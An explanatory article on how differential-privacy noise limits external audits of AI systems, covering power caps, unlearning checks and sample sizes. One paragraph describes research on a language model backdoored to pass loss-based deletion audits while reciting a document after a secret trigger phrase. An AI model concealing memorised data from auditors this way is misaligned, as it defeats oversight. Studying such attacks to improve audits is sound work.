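# How privacy noise in AI outputs limits external audits

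## What output randomization is and what an external audit tests

A regulator wants to know whether a lender's screening model approves applicants from two groups at similar rates. The lender's records show 1,000 applicants in each group, with 600 approvals in one and 500 in the other. Before sending these figures, the lender adds a random number to each so that nobody can tell from the table whether a particular person applied or was approved. The regulator sees 602 and 499 approvals. Some of any difference between the groups in such a table comes from chance, since another thousand applicants would have given slightly different rates, and some now comes from the lender's noise, whose size the lender chooses.

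*Output randomization* means adding chance to what a system returns, so that the same input can give different outputs. Companies do it to protect the people in their data, and sometimes to make a model harder to attack or copy. Its most fully developed form is *differential privacy* (DP), a mathematical guarantee about how much one person's record can affect a release. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) lists the 2020 US Census, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the users of DP. An external auditor, someone outside the company who checks its system, usually cannot see the model's parameters or training data and has to reason from the randomized outputs.

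The effect of the noise depends heavily on the size of the counts. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) gives selection rates from pymetrics, a vendor of hiring algorithms: 58.3% for White applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's threshold of 0.8. But the paper also argues that when one vendor serves many hiring processes, each position should be tested separately, and the counts then get small. A random error of two people changes the selection rate by only 0.2 percentage points in a group of 1,000, but by ten points in a group of 20.

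### The guarantee

Write M for the randomized procedure that turns a dataset into a release. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

*Neighbouring datasets* differ in one person's record. So the formula compares the world in which the lender holds your application with the world in which it does not, and requires every possible release to be about equally likely in both. The parameter ε sets what "about" means. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of 1.1, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide to private machine learning, people usually choose ε below 1 for database statistics but accept values up to 10 in deep learning, where the permitted factor is about 22,000. (A factor that large promises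 very little by itself.)

The other parameter, δ, is a small allowance for outputs that break the e^ε rule. It has to stay far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that if δ is slightly more than 1/n, a procedure that picks one person at random and publishes their whole record still satisfies the definition.

The company chooses what counts as "one record", and an auditor needs to know what it chose. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) describes a table that Facebook prepared for outside researchers, with counts of how users had clicked, liked and shared web links. Its neighbouring datasets differed in one action by one user, not in everything one user had done. A per-action guarantee can be much weaker when applied to all of a user's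 actions. In the paper's illustration, a guarantee of ε = 0.001 per action gives someone with 1,000 actions roughly the protection of ε = 1, and someone with 3,000 actions roughly that of ε = 3.

Likewise, if two datasets differ in k records, the guarantee between them weakens from ε to kε. At ε = 0.1, changing 100 records can shift output probabilities by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. Differential privacy therefore does not directly guarantee that a pattern across hundreds of records, such as a difference in approval rates between two large groups, will stay hidden.

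### How the noise works

The *Laplace mechanism* adds random noise to a number. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak at zero with tails that fall off exponentially) of scale s/ε, where the sensitivity s is the most that one person's record can change the number. For a count, s = 1. Suppose a hospital has three patients with some disease and publishes the count at ε = 1, and the noisy count is 4. The probability density at 4 is ½e⁻¹ if the true count is three and ½e⁻² if it is two. The ratio is e, the most that ε = 1 allows.

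The *Gaussian mechanism* uses the normal distribution instead, with standard deviation s√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, and needs a δ above zero. The *Comprehensive Guide* works through the average body mass index of 100 people, with individual values limited to between 10 and 60. One person can move that average by 0.5, so at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.4. A true average of 24.8 could easily come out anywhere from 18 to 32, which is to say from underweight to obese. (This standard formula carries a proof only for ε below 1, as *How to DP-fy ML* points out, so the example sits right at its edge.)

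*Randomized response*, which handles yes/no values, is older than differential privacy. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys on embarrassing subjects. Each person flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes says yes with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is no says yes with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is three, so ε = ln 3, about 1.1. In general, randomized response reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) and the opposite answer otherwise.

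Laplace noise on a total is usually *central noise*, which a trusted party adds once, after collecting the exact records and computing the statistic. Randomized response is *local noise*, which goes onto each record before anyone adds them up. If 600 of 1,000 people in a health survey have a condition, an agency using central noise might publish 598 or 603. With the coin flips, it would expect about 550 yes answers, subtract the 250 that the second coin produces on average, and conclude that 300 of the remaining 500 answers, or 60%, were a truthful yes. Both methods are correct on average, but the local estimate is less precise. At ε = ln 3, its standard deviation is about 27 people, compared with about 1.3 for central Laplace noise. Cryptographic protocols can recover much of the lost precision by having every participant add a little noise inside a joint computation, so that no single party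 sees the raw answers.

For all of these mechanisms, *post-processing* cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. The same ε still applies after someone doubles a noisy count, rounds it, or feeds it into a regression. An auditor therefore cannot recover the exact table by processing the released one. The company can also tidy the table without weakening privacy, but this is often a bad idea. Facebook's counts included some negative numbers because of the Gaussian noise, and Kifer and colleagues defend leaving them in, since replacing them with zero would bias every estimate built on the counts.

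Privacy losses add up across releases, a property called *composition*. Five releases at ε = 0.1 each have a total privacy loss of at most ε = 0.5. Sharper accounting gives a smaller total over many releases, in exchange for a slightly larger δ. Because losses accumulate, companies speak of a privacy budget. An auditor could average the noise away by asking a noisy system the same question a thousand times, but cannot expect to do so because the queries would use up the budget.

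### Where the noise enters

Noise can enter during training. The usual method limits how far each training example can push the model at each step and adds Gaussian noise to the combined push. The company adds this noise only during training, and it becomes part of the model's weights. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the guarantee covers the weights and everything computed from them, and the company can publish the model or answer unlimited queries without weakening it. An auditor can measure how this model treats two groups without any added privacy noise, because each query returns the model's actual decision. But the training noise still limits what an auditor can learn about whether a certain person was in the training data, however many queries they send. It also means that two honest runs on the same data give different models, which makes it harder to establish that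 a model has not changed.

A company can instead keep noise out of the model and add it to each answer. *How to DP-fy ML* describes this as suitable when users reach the model only through a trusted server, and notes that it comes with an inference budget, a cap on the number of predictions a user may obtain. The cap is reasonable for a customer who needs forty predictions, but an audit may need thousands.

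The company can also add noise only to an aggregate report, like the lender's table. This option distorts answers to questions about groups the least. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what data auditors need, found that auditors can accurately compute measures of parity between groups from noisy tables of correct and incorrect decisions. It adds that the company should tell them the sample sizes and the privacy budget. Kifer and colleagues similarly argue that users can adjust their inferences for the noise only if they know exactly what the company did to the data. This adjustment, which builds the known distribution of the noise into the estimates and error bars, is called *noise-aware inference*.

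Knowing where noise is added is not enough to tell whether it affects anyone besides the auditor. The *Comprehensive Guide* gives the example of a film service that picks recommendations by a DP lottery, with each film's chances depending on its ratings. Films rated 9, 6 and 4 are picked with probabilities of 77%, 17% and 6%. The lottery is how the service actually behaves, so some viewers get the lowest-rated film. This kind of noise is *decision noise*. *Reporting noise* affects only what the auditor sees.

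An auditor who confuses noise added to the log with noise in the decisions themselves can reach the wrong verdict. Suppose a model would approve 60% of one group and 50% of another, the rules allow a gap of up to eight points, and the auditor receives a log in which the coin-flip scheme has randomized every answer. The log shows approval rates of about 55% and 50%. If the lender randomized only the log, the auditor should double the observed gap to recover the ten-point gap that applicants experienced, which violates the rules. If the coin flips determined the lending decisions, applicants experienced a five-point gap and the lender complies, at least on this measure. Because the log looks the same in both cases, the auditor needs another source of information to determine where the lender added the noise.

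### The audit as a hypothesis test

Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, treat an external audit as a statistical test. Their set-up allows the audited system to be random, so it already covers decision noise. The auditor states a *null hypothesis*, gathers input-output pairs, and rejects the null only if the evidence against it is strong enough. For the lender, the null hypothesis is that it complies, meaning that the gap Δ between the two approval rates is within the tolerance τ (Δ ≤ τ).

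Three quantities describe how good such a test is. The *false-alarm rate*, a, is the probability that it indicates a difference when there is none. *Power* is the probability that it detects a real difference. *Sample complexity* is the number of observations it needs to reach a stated reliability. Without privacy noise, the textbook formula gives about 385 applicants per group to distinguish approval rates of 60% and 50% with a = 5% and power of 80%, and about 1,530 to distinguish 60% from 55%. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample, and privacy noise increases it further.

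When the rules allow a tolerance τ, the number of observations an audit needs depends on the distance between the gap Δ and τ. Distinguishing a ten-point gap from an eight-point limit takes roughly 25 times as many observations as distinguishing it from zero. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) used a test that checks the evidence after every query and stops once it is sufficient either way. When a model's gap was near the tolerance, the test often reached no conclusion within a realistic number of queries, even though the models were fixed classifiers whose answers contained no noise.

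The choice of null hypothesis also determines which side the noise disadvantages. Cen and Alur compare this choice to a legal presumption. If the law presumes compliance, the auditor carries the burden of proof, and noise that lowers the power of the test favours the company. If the company must instead prove that its gap is within tolerance, its own noise makes that harder, which gives it a reason to use less noise or offer better evidence.

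External audits ask many things, but noise bears most directly on three questions:

- **Is this the same model?** An auditor approved one version in March and wants to know whether the company still serves it in June. The null hypothesis is that both versions give each answer with the same probability. When answers are random, a single changed answer proves nothing, so the auditor has to compare whole distributions.
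- **Was this record used, or has the company deleted it?** The two possibilities are neighbouring datasets, so this is the very comparison that differential privacy sets out to blur, and the definition puts a ceiling on the power of any test.
- **Does the system treat groups differently?** Here the null hypothesis is Δ ≤ τ, and the evidence is spread over many people's records.

The research literature usually uses "DP auditing" for a different kind of test, which Annamalai and colleagues define as checking whether software keeps the privacy promise its makers claim for it. The tester picks two neighbouring datasets, runs the mechanism many times, and tries to guess from each output which dataset went in. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes how the tester uses the error rates to compute a lower bound on the true ε. A bound above the claimed ε is evidence of a violation. These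 tests are needed. Manual checks found that most implementations of the sparse vector technique, a well-known DP algorithm, were not differentially private. NIST, the US standards agency, has warned that a lack of standards can create challenges for using the technology, and its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is meant to help organizations judge vendors' claims. Being able to tell the two datasets apart too reliably shows a privacy tester that there is a bug, but it would give an external auditor the answer to a question about a deleted record. A lender's noise can also pass every privacy test even if its model turns down one group twice as often as the other.

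## The limit privacy sets on any test between two versions

Differential privacy caps the power of every test between neighbouring datasets, and the cap follows from the definition in a few lines. Suppose an auditor has to decide whether a lender produced a release from dataset D, which lacks a certain applicant's record, or from D′, which contains it. The null hypothesis is D. Whatever method the auditor uses, it comes down to a set S of outputs that lead the auditor to reject the null. The false-alarm rate a is the probability that the release falls in S when the lender used D, and the power is the probability that it falls in S when the lender used D′. Putting S into the definition gives

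power ≤ e^ε · a + δ

The definition also covers the outputs outside S. These have probability 1 − a under D and 1 − power under D′, so 1 − a ≤ e^ε(1 − power) + δ, which rearranges to

power ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − a − δ)

The power cannot exceed the smaller of the two right-hand sides. This cap holds for any auditor, even one with unlimited computing power who already knows everybody else's record. Conversely, if every test between every pair of neighbours obeys the cap, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private, so the cap is equivalent to the definition. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, credit the statisticians Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou with first viewing differential privacy as a hypothesis test, in 2010.

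With δ = 0, the highest possible power is:

| ε | False-alarm rate 5% | False-alarm rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.027 |
| 2 | 0.369 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.201 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

An auditor who ignored the release and rejected the null at random 5% of the time would have 5% power. At ε = 0.1, the best possible test with the same false positive rate adds half a percentage point. At ε = 3, power is capped at 95% if the auditor accepts a 5% false positive rate, but at 20% if the auditor accepts only 1%.

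Simple mechanisms reach the cap. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the true count is two or three at the hospital that publishes its patient count with Laplace noise at ε = 1. For a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor should answer "three" only if the noisy count is above 4.3. When the true count is three, this happens 13.6% of the time, the figure in the table.

### Trade-off functions and Gaussian differential privacy

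A *trade-off function* completely describes what a mechanism hides, while a single (ε, δ) pair describes it only roughly. For each false-alarm rate, the function gives the lowest missed-detection rate (one minus the power) that any test can achieve. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test that achieves this minimum rejects the null on the outputs whose probability under D′ is highest relative to their probability under D.

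Dong and colleagues use trade-off functions to define privacy directly. In their most important case, *Gaussian differential privacy* with parameter μ, telling neighbouring datasets apart must be at least as hard as the following task. Someone draws one number from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and you have to say whether its mean was 0 or μ. The power of any test is then at most

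Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x. For a = 5%, Φ⁻¹(a) is −1.645, so at μ = 1 the cap is Φ(−0.645), or 0.26. It is 0.13 at μ = 0.5 and 0.91 at μ = 3. Dong and colleagues regard 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically not private, since an attacker can then hold both kinds of error to 7%. To get this guarantee for a number with sensitivity s, the company adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s/μ. The same curve also turns up when a company uses other kinds of noise, because the combined trade-off function of many small private releases approaches it.

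The way a company describes its noise can greatly change an auditor's conclusions. A company whose Gaussian noise gives μ = 1 can truthfully advertise ε = 4 with δ of about 0.00005. An auditor who put those numbers into the formula from the start of this section would get a cap of 98% and might think a deletion test worth running, but the real cap is 26%. The pair (4, 0.00005) is one point on a curve of pairs that all hold for the same mechanism. In *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, a guide to the privacy protections of the 2020 US Census, Kifer, Abowd and colleagues (2022) compare looking at one such point to "trying to understand an elephant by studying a single hair on its tail". An auditor should ask for the distribution of the noise, or at least the whole curve.

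### Versions that differ in many records

When δ = 0, the cap on power for versions that differ in k records uses the weaker guarantee kε in place of ε. (Under Gaussian DP, μ becomes kμ.) At ε = 0.1 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the cap is 0.136 for ten records, 0.369 for twenty and 0.953 for thirty. It permits 80% power only if the versions differ in at least 28 records.

The cap stops being informative at this false-alarm rate once kε reaches about 3, which takes 300 records at ε = 0.01 but only three at ε = 1.

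Multiplying ε by k gives a valid but somewhat loose limit on the auditor's power. A tighter limit comes from changing one dataset into the other one record at a time. The one-record cap limits how much each change can raise the probability of rejection, so the auditor can apply that cap k times, using each result as the false-alarm rate for the next step. With ε = 0.1 and a 5% false-alarm rate, thirty steps limit power to 75%, while multiplying ε by k gives a limit of 95%. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, derived the exact maximum gap between power and false-alarm rate. For two records at ε = 1 it is 0.632, while the kε formula gives 0.762. A noisy count reaches the exact maximum, so no tighter bound is possible.

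The cap is only an upper limit on what an auditor can find out, so a cap close to 1 does not mean that a good test exists. Suppose two versions of the lender's file differ in 400 records, but each of the 400 is an approval in both versions. The noisy count of approvals then has the same distribution for both versions, and no test of that count can do better than guessing, even though kε is 40. To show that detection is possible, someone has to produce a test and measure its power.

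The guarantee also compares one procedure run on two datasets. If the company rewrites its training code, changes the architecture or replaces most of its data, no inequality of this kind connects the old model to the new one, or at best a useless one does. A model with DP training at ε = 0.1 could start rejecting every applicant after somebody changes the decision threshold, and an auditor would notice within a few queries. (Local noise on the answers is different. It makes any two values of an answer hard to tell apart, whichever model produced them, and the obstacle is then the number of answers the auditor can collect.)

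Differential privacy also does not aim to hide facts about populations. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues give the example of the study that linked smoking to cancer. You or an insurer can use its findings to infer that a chain smoker born after the study ended has a raised risk of lung cancer, but the study did not breach that person's privacy because it never had their data. A difference in approval rates between two large groups is the same sort of fact, since it would still show up if any one applicant's record were removed.

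### Was this person's record deleted?

The cap matters most when an auditor asks whether a company deleted one person's record from a model's training data, because the two versions are then neighbours. The auditor first needs to check whether the company's guarantee covers adding or removing a record. Some guarantees cover only replacing one record with another and assume that the number of records is public. Under such a guarantee, an exact record count would reveal a deletion.

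Suppose a person, Alice, asks a company to delete her record, and an auditor presumes that the company complied unless the evidence shows otherwise. At ε = 0.1, the best test with a 5% false-alarm rate catches 55 of every 1,000 companies that kept the record and wrongly accuses 50 of every 1,000 that deleted it. An auditor who starts out thinking compliance is 50% likely can't become more than 52.5% confident either way, whatever the output. Even at ε = 1, the test is useless for enforcement if most companies comply. If one company in a hundred ignores the request, fewer than 3% of the accusations would be correct. If the noise was added during training, these figures hold no matter how many queries the auditor sends.

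In one sense this is harmless, because the inequality that stops the auditor also stops an insurer or a stalker from learning about Alice from the model. The same inequality also defines the formal standard for deletion. *Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though certain records had never been in its training data. A method is (ε, δ)-*certified* if the resulting model is as hard to distinguish from one retrained without those records as the DP inequality requires. If the original training was ε-DP for adding or removing one record, the untouched model already meets this standard. A company could therefore ignore Alice's deletion request and still hold the same mathematical certificate, at the same ε, as a company that ran a certified unlearning method.

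This argument covers only the model and the effect of one record. If the company ignores k requests, the bound weakens to kε, and k can be large. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google alone received 3.2 million deletion requests between 2014 and 2019. The argument also doesn't cover the company's database. If the company keeps Alice's file, a hacker can steal it, or the company can use it next year to train a model without noise, and no test of this year's model would reveal that the file exists. The paper names Everalbum and Clearview AI as companies that kept personal data after explicit requests to delete it. The legal duty to delete therefore still matters when the model barely depends on the record, but testing outputs is the wrong way to check whether a company has met it.

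Lin and colleagues also built an economic model of deletion audits, but it is too optimistic about repeated inspections. Their auditor runs m independent inspections and treats any failed inspection as a violation. With their simplifying assumptions, the probability of catching a violation is 1 − e^(−mε), so five inspections at ε = 1 would succeed 99% of the time. But five tests of the same model all use one release, so the cap applies to their combined result. Even if their false alarms are independent and add up to a joint rate of 23%, their joint power cannot exceed 61%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that tests of one model may make correlated errors and leave this to future work. Their qualitative conclusion, that the best number of inspections can fall as deletion requests increase, is more robust. More requests give companies a reason to unlearn less thoroughly, which makes violations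 easier to detect.

### Deletion audits without a strong privacy guarantee

If a model carries no meaningful privacy guarantee, the cap doesn't limit the audit. The company can retrain without the deleted data (*exact unlearning*) or adjust the existing model (*approximate unlearning*), which needs less computation. The auditor then has to work out what a model that had never seen the data would look like, which is difficult. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (Xu and Strohmer, 2025) points out that the usual guarantees compare the company's model with a retrained model that is random and that nobody has. The available checks can also contradict each other. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, describes models that pass one criterion for deletion and fail another, and warns that companies may report only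 the favourable result.

*Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment in which a standard check went badly wrong. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on 1,000 texts. They then repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting point without 200 of them, using three random seeds. The check was a membership-inference test, which looks for signs that a model fits certain texts better than it should if it had never seen them. Its score here is the probability that it ranks a random deleted text above a random comparison text, so 0.5 is chance. Gulati and Wunder accepted any score from 0.45 to 0.55.

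The retrained models had not been fine-tuned on the 200 texts, so they should have passed. They did pass on a collection of scientific abstracts, with scores of about 0.47. But on a collection of book excerpts, Llama scored 0.12 and Qwen scored 0.26, far outside the accepted range. The comparison texts came from different books than the deleted ones, and the test detected that difference. When Gulati and Wunder drew new comparison texts from the same pool as the deleted ones, Qwen's score rose to 0.52. An auditor without the retrained models could have wrongly accused a company that had complied with the law.

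They then tried three families of approximate unlearning on the combination of Llama and abstracts, where the test was sound. To pass, a model had to meet three conditions. Its membership score had to be near chance. Its loss on the deleted texts had to move at least half as far as it does under retraining, with little movement on the retained texts. And its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, could rise by at most 10%. No configuration passed. Four of seven settings of one method, which trains the model to do worse on the deleted texts, did reach chance on the membership test on average. But their perplexity on the retained texts rose at least twelvefold, and in the worst case about 49 million times. These models had "forgotten" the texts only because they no longer worked. (The experiment used small models and a limited set of configurations, so it does not rule out the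 methods in general.)

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, measured the same kind of failure on the ε scale. In each run, they trained a model on the data to be kept plus a random half of some candidate data, then applied the unlearning method to that half. The auditor saw the final model and had to guess which candidates had been used in training. With good unlearning, the auditor should do no better than chance. They calculated a lower bound on ε, with 95% confidence, from the number of correct guesses.

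On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the auditor guessed about 3,000 of 4,500 candidate images. For randomly chosen images, the lower bound was about 80 both for further training on the retained data alone and for a method that first raises the loss on the deleted images. It was 142.5 for a method with a certificate, but the certificate's proof assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks do not have. On Shakespeare's plays, the bounds for the same three methods were much lower, at 16, 0.17 and 4.2, so a method's score on one kind of data is a poor guide to its score on another.

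Methods whose certificates do apply to neural networks did far better, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looks. For one such method, the lower bound stayed near zero even when the certified ε was 100,000. An ε that large gives no meaningful guarantee, yet the audit still detected nothing. But the auditor had only six batches of 750 images to guess about, over 100 runs, and by the paper's formula even a perfect score would have given a lower bound of only about 3.2. Sarmasarkar and colleagues ask how much of the gap between the certified ε and the lower bound comes from a weak auditor. They found a much smaller gap on simpler problems with convex losses, where their best lower bound for one method with a certified ε of 10 was about 2.5.

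This kind of audit needs a lot of cooperation from the company, because the auditor has to run its training and unlearning dozens of times and know the starting weights and the order of the data. The result is about the algorithm and does not show whether the company ran it when Alice asked.

Even without privacy noise, a single model can be hard to judge because training is random. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) describes an audit that retrains a financial model under many random seeds, with and without a given period. The audit divides the difference in average loss on that period by the standard deviation across seeds. If the losses are roughly normal, this ratio plays the same role as μ in Gaussian differential privacy. At a ratio of 1, an auditor who measured that loss on only the deployed model would have 26% power at a 5% false-alarm rate. Retraining many times can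 establish that the deleted period leaves a trace on average, but the verdict on the deployed model remains uncertain.

Deleted texts are much easier to identify with access to the model from both before and after the deletion. Gulati and Wunder identified them by comparing the loss on each text across the two models. Under exact retraining, their two best detectors ranked a deleted text above a retained one more than 99% of the time. The flags are less reliable when deletions are rare. With one deleted text per hundred retained ones, they project that only 37% to 79% of the flagged texts would really have been deleted. Routine updates also complicate the comparison because they change the loss too. Further training on 200 new abstracts, with no deletion, moved the loss on the supposedly deleted texts 13% as far as real retraining did.

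All of these tests assume that the company is not trying to deceive the auditor. Che and colleagues describe a model whose loss on a document looks the same as its loss on unseen text, but which recites the document word for word after a secret trigger phrase. They built this into language models with billions of parameters. A single prompt recovered the text, while the standard loss-based audits found nothing wrong. Doing this requires control over the training run, which the company under audit has but someone who only slips a few documents into another company's training data does not.

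### Proofs about the training process

The cap applies to conclusions drawn from the release, not to evidence about how the company made the model. That evidence can settle a question about one record without revealing anyone else's data.

*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind. The company first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes its dataset and model without revealing them. It then proves that it trained the model on the committed data using an agreed procedure. When Alice asks for deletion, the company runs an agreed unlearning procedure, proves that it did so, and adds her record to a committed list of deleted records. Alice gets a proof that her record is on the list, and the company must prove at every later update that nothing on the list is in the training data. An auditor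 can check the updates on everyone's behalf.

This also avoids a problem with inspecting the weights directly. Eisenhofer and colleagues cite earlier work that found training can produce the same parameters with or without a given record. A company could therefore keep the record and point to another dataset that would have produced the same model. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes defences against such forgeries and extends the proofs to deleting single features or whole classes of data.

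The main obstacle is computing time. Eisenhofer and colleagues tested their system on a linear regression with 100 records of ten features each, which an ordinary computer fits in a fraction of a second. Proving the training took four and a half minutes on a server. Proving the deletion of ten records took five minutes with full retraining and 53 seconds with the fastest approximate method. For a neural network with four hidden neurons, the training proof took 24 minutes. They did not try to optimize the proof system, but these models are still far smaller than one with a billion parameters. With an approximate method, the proof also shows only that the company ran the agreed procedure. It would be valid even if that procedure were one of those that Sarmasarkar and colleagues found to leave large traces.

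A dishonest company has other ways around the system. It can add Alice's data back under a fake user's name, so that it counts as a new record in the proof. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest that a public log of added records might expose this, but two honest users can have identical data, so a match would not prove bad faith. The company can also keep a copy of her file outside the committed dataset, or prove everything about one model and serve customers another.

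## How many extra samples noise costs the auditor

The cap on power in the previous section applies to two versions that differ in one record. A gap between groups is spread over many records, so an auditor can often make up for the noise by collecting more records. The number needed depends mainly on whether the company adds noise once to a total or separately to every answer.

Suppose a lender approves 45% of one group and 55% of another. An auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using a two-sided test (one that would report a gap in either direction) with a 5% false-alarm rate. Without noise, the observed gap between two groups of n applicants has variance

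(0.45 × 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.45)/n = 0.495/n

By the normal approximation, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times the standard deviation of the estimated gap. The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives a real gap of this size an 80% chance of crossing the threshold. The auditor therefore needs n = 2.80² × 0.495/0.10², or about 390 applicants per group. The same condition gives the sample size needed with noise, once the auditor works out how the noise changes the variance and the gap.

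### Total variation and Hellinger distance

The theorems on this subject use two measures of how far apart two distributions are. *Total variation* distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. For a single approval decision at rates of 45% and 55%, TV is the gap between the rates, 0.10. When the auditor sees only one observation, power can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the TV.

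The *squared Hellinger distance* is

H² = ½ Σ (√P(x) − √Q(x))²

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. For 45% and 55% it is about 0.005. Unlike total variation, it has a simple formula for many independent observations: the squared distance between two samples of size n is 1 − (1 − H²)ⁿ. Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*, showed that this number is exactly the advantage (power minus false-alarm rate) of a certain randomized test. The advantage is therefore at least 1 − e^(−nH²), which reaches two thirds at n = 1.1/H², or about 220 decisions here. No test can do better by more than a constant factor, so the noiseless sample complexity is of order 1/H².

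This result applies when the auditor is choosing between two fully specified possibilities, such as whether a single group's approval rate is 45% or 55%. With the error rates of the running example, that takes about 195 decisions. Comparing two groups takes twice as many decisions from each group, because the auditor has to estimate both rates.

Total variation and Hellinger distance can rank the same problems very differently. An auditor might want to know whether a model that must never approve a certain kind of application actually approves 1% of them. The total variation distance between approval rates of 0% and 1% is 0.01, a tenth of the distance between 45% and 55%, but H² is about 0.005 for both pairs. The auditor needs few samples because a single approval proves the violation, and 161 applications give an 80% chance of seeing one if the model approves 1%. With noise, a compliant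 model can also produce approvals, so a single approval no longer proves a violation.

### Central noise adds to the bill

Now let the lender publish each group's number of approvals with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and the group sizes exactly. Each applicant counts towards only one of the two totals, so the pair of them satisfies ε-differential privacy for a change in one applicant's decision. The noise on each count has variance 2/ε². Dividing the counts by n to get rates, and adding up the two groups, gives the condition

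0.495/n + 4/(ε²n²) = (0.10/2.80)²

The auditor needs about 397 applicants per group at ε = 1, barely more than without noise, and about 790 at ε = 0.1.

Canonne and colleagues work through nearly the same case. Someone tosses a coin that lands heads with probability (1 + Δ)/2 or (1 − Δ)/2, and the best ε-private test needs a number of tosses of order

1/Δ² + 1/(Δε)

Both terms come from the count of heads. After n tosses, the expected counts under the two possibilities differ by nΔ. This difference has to exceed both the sampling error, which is of order √n, and the noise, which is of order 1/ε. Exceeding the sampling error takes on the order of 1/Δ² tosses, and exceeding the noise takes on the order of 1/(Δε). The noise therefore requires more tosses than the sampling error only when ε is smaller than Δ. With a ten-point gap, the two requirements are about equal at ε = 0.1, where the lender's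 noise doubled the auditor's sample.

Central noise, which is added to the totals, matters relatively less for small gaps. Detecting a one-percentage-point gap around 50% takes about 39,200 applicants per group without noise, and noise at ε = 0.1 raises this by only 2%. Central noise is therefore a minor obstacle for an auditor looking for subtle discrimination in a large population.

With noise, the number of samples the auditor needs to tell any two yes/no distributions apart becomes 1/H² + 1/(ε·TV). Auditing the model that should approve nothing takes more samples under this formula because TV is so small. At ε = 1, the auditor can no longer treat a published count of one or two as proof, since noise alone often produces such a count. Keeping false alarms to 5% requires a count above 2.3, and reaching 80% power then takes about 440 applications instead of 161.

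To handle distributions with more than two outcomes, Canonne and colleagues modify the classical likelihood-ratio test, which scores each observation x as log(P(x)/Q(x)) and picks P if the total is high enough. The classical test is not private, because an outcome that is common under P and very rare under Q has a very large score, so one person's data could decide the result. The private version *clamps* each score, replacing any score above ε with ε and any score below a similar negative limit with that limit. One person's data can then change the total by at most 2ε, so adding Laplace noise of scale 2 is enough for ε-differential privacy.

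In the 45%/55% example, an approval scores log(0.55/0.45), about 0.2, and a rejection scores −0.2. At ε = 0.1, the clamp cuts these to 0.1 and −0.1, which makes the test equivalent to one that adds Laplace noise of scale 10 to the number of approvals. If ε is above 0.2, the clamp does nothing. In general, when ε exceeds the largest possible score, the sample complexity is of order 1/H², as it is without privacy.

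When the clamp does remove something, the formula is more complicated. Let τ be the total amount by which P exceeds e^ε·Q, or Q exceeds e^ε·P, whichever is larger. Trim off these excesses and rescale what is left into two distributions P′ and Q′. The sample complexity is of order

1/(ετ + (1 − τ)·H²(P′, Q′))

The ετ term is the evidence from outcomes with very lopsided odds, after noise has scaled it by ε. Noise does not reduce the rest of the evidence.

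Noise can change which test is best. Suppose an old model approves half of all applicants and rejects half, while a new version approves 50.9%, rejects 48.9% and refers 0.2% to manual review. Without noise, the auditor should wait for a referral, which takes on the order of 1,000 applicants. At ε = 0.1, counting referrals takes on the order of 10,000. At ε = 0.01, it would take 100,000, so the auditor should instead count approvals and referrals together and look for the one-point shift, which takes about 20,000 applicants. The simple formula for yes/no outcomes would have predicted 2,000 at ε = 0.1, a fifth of the number needed.

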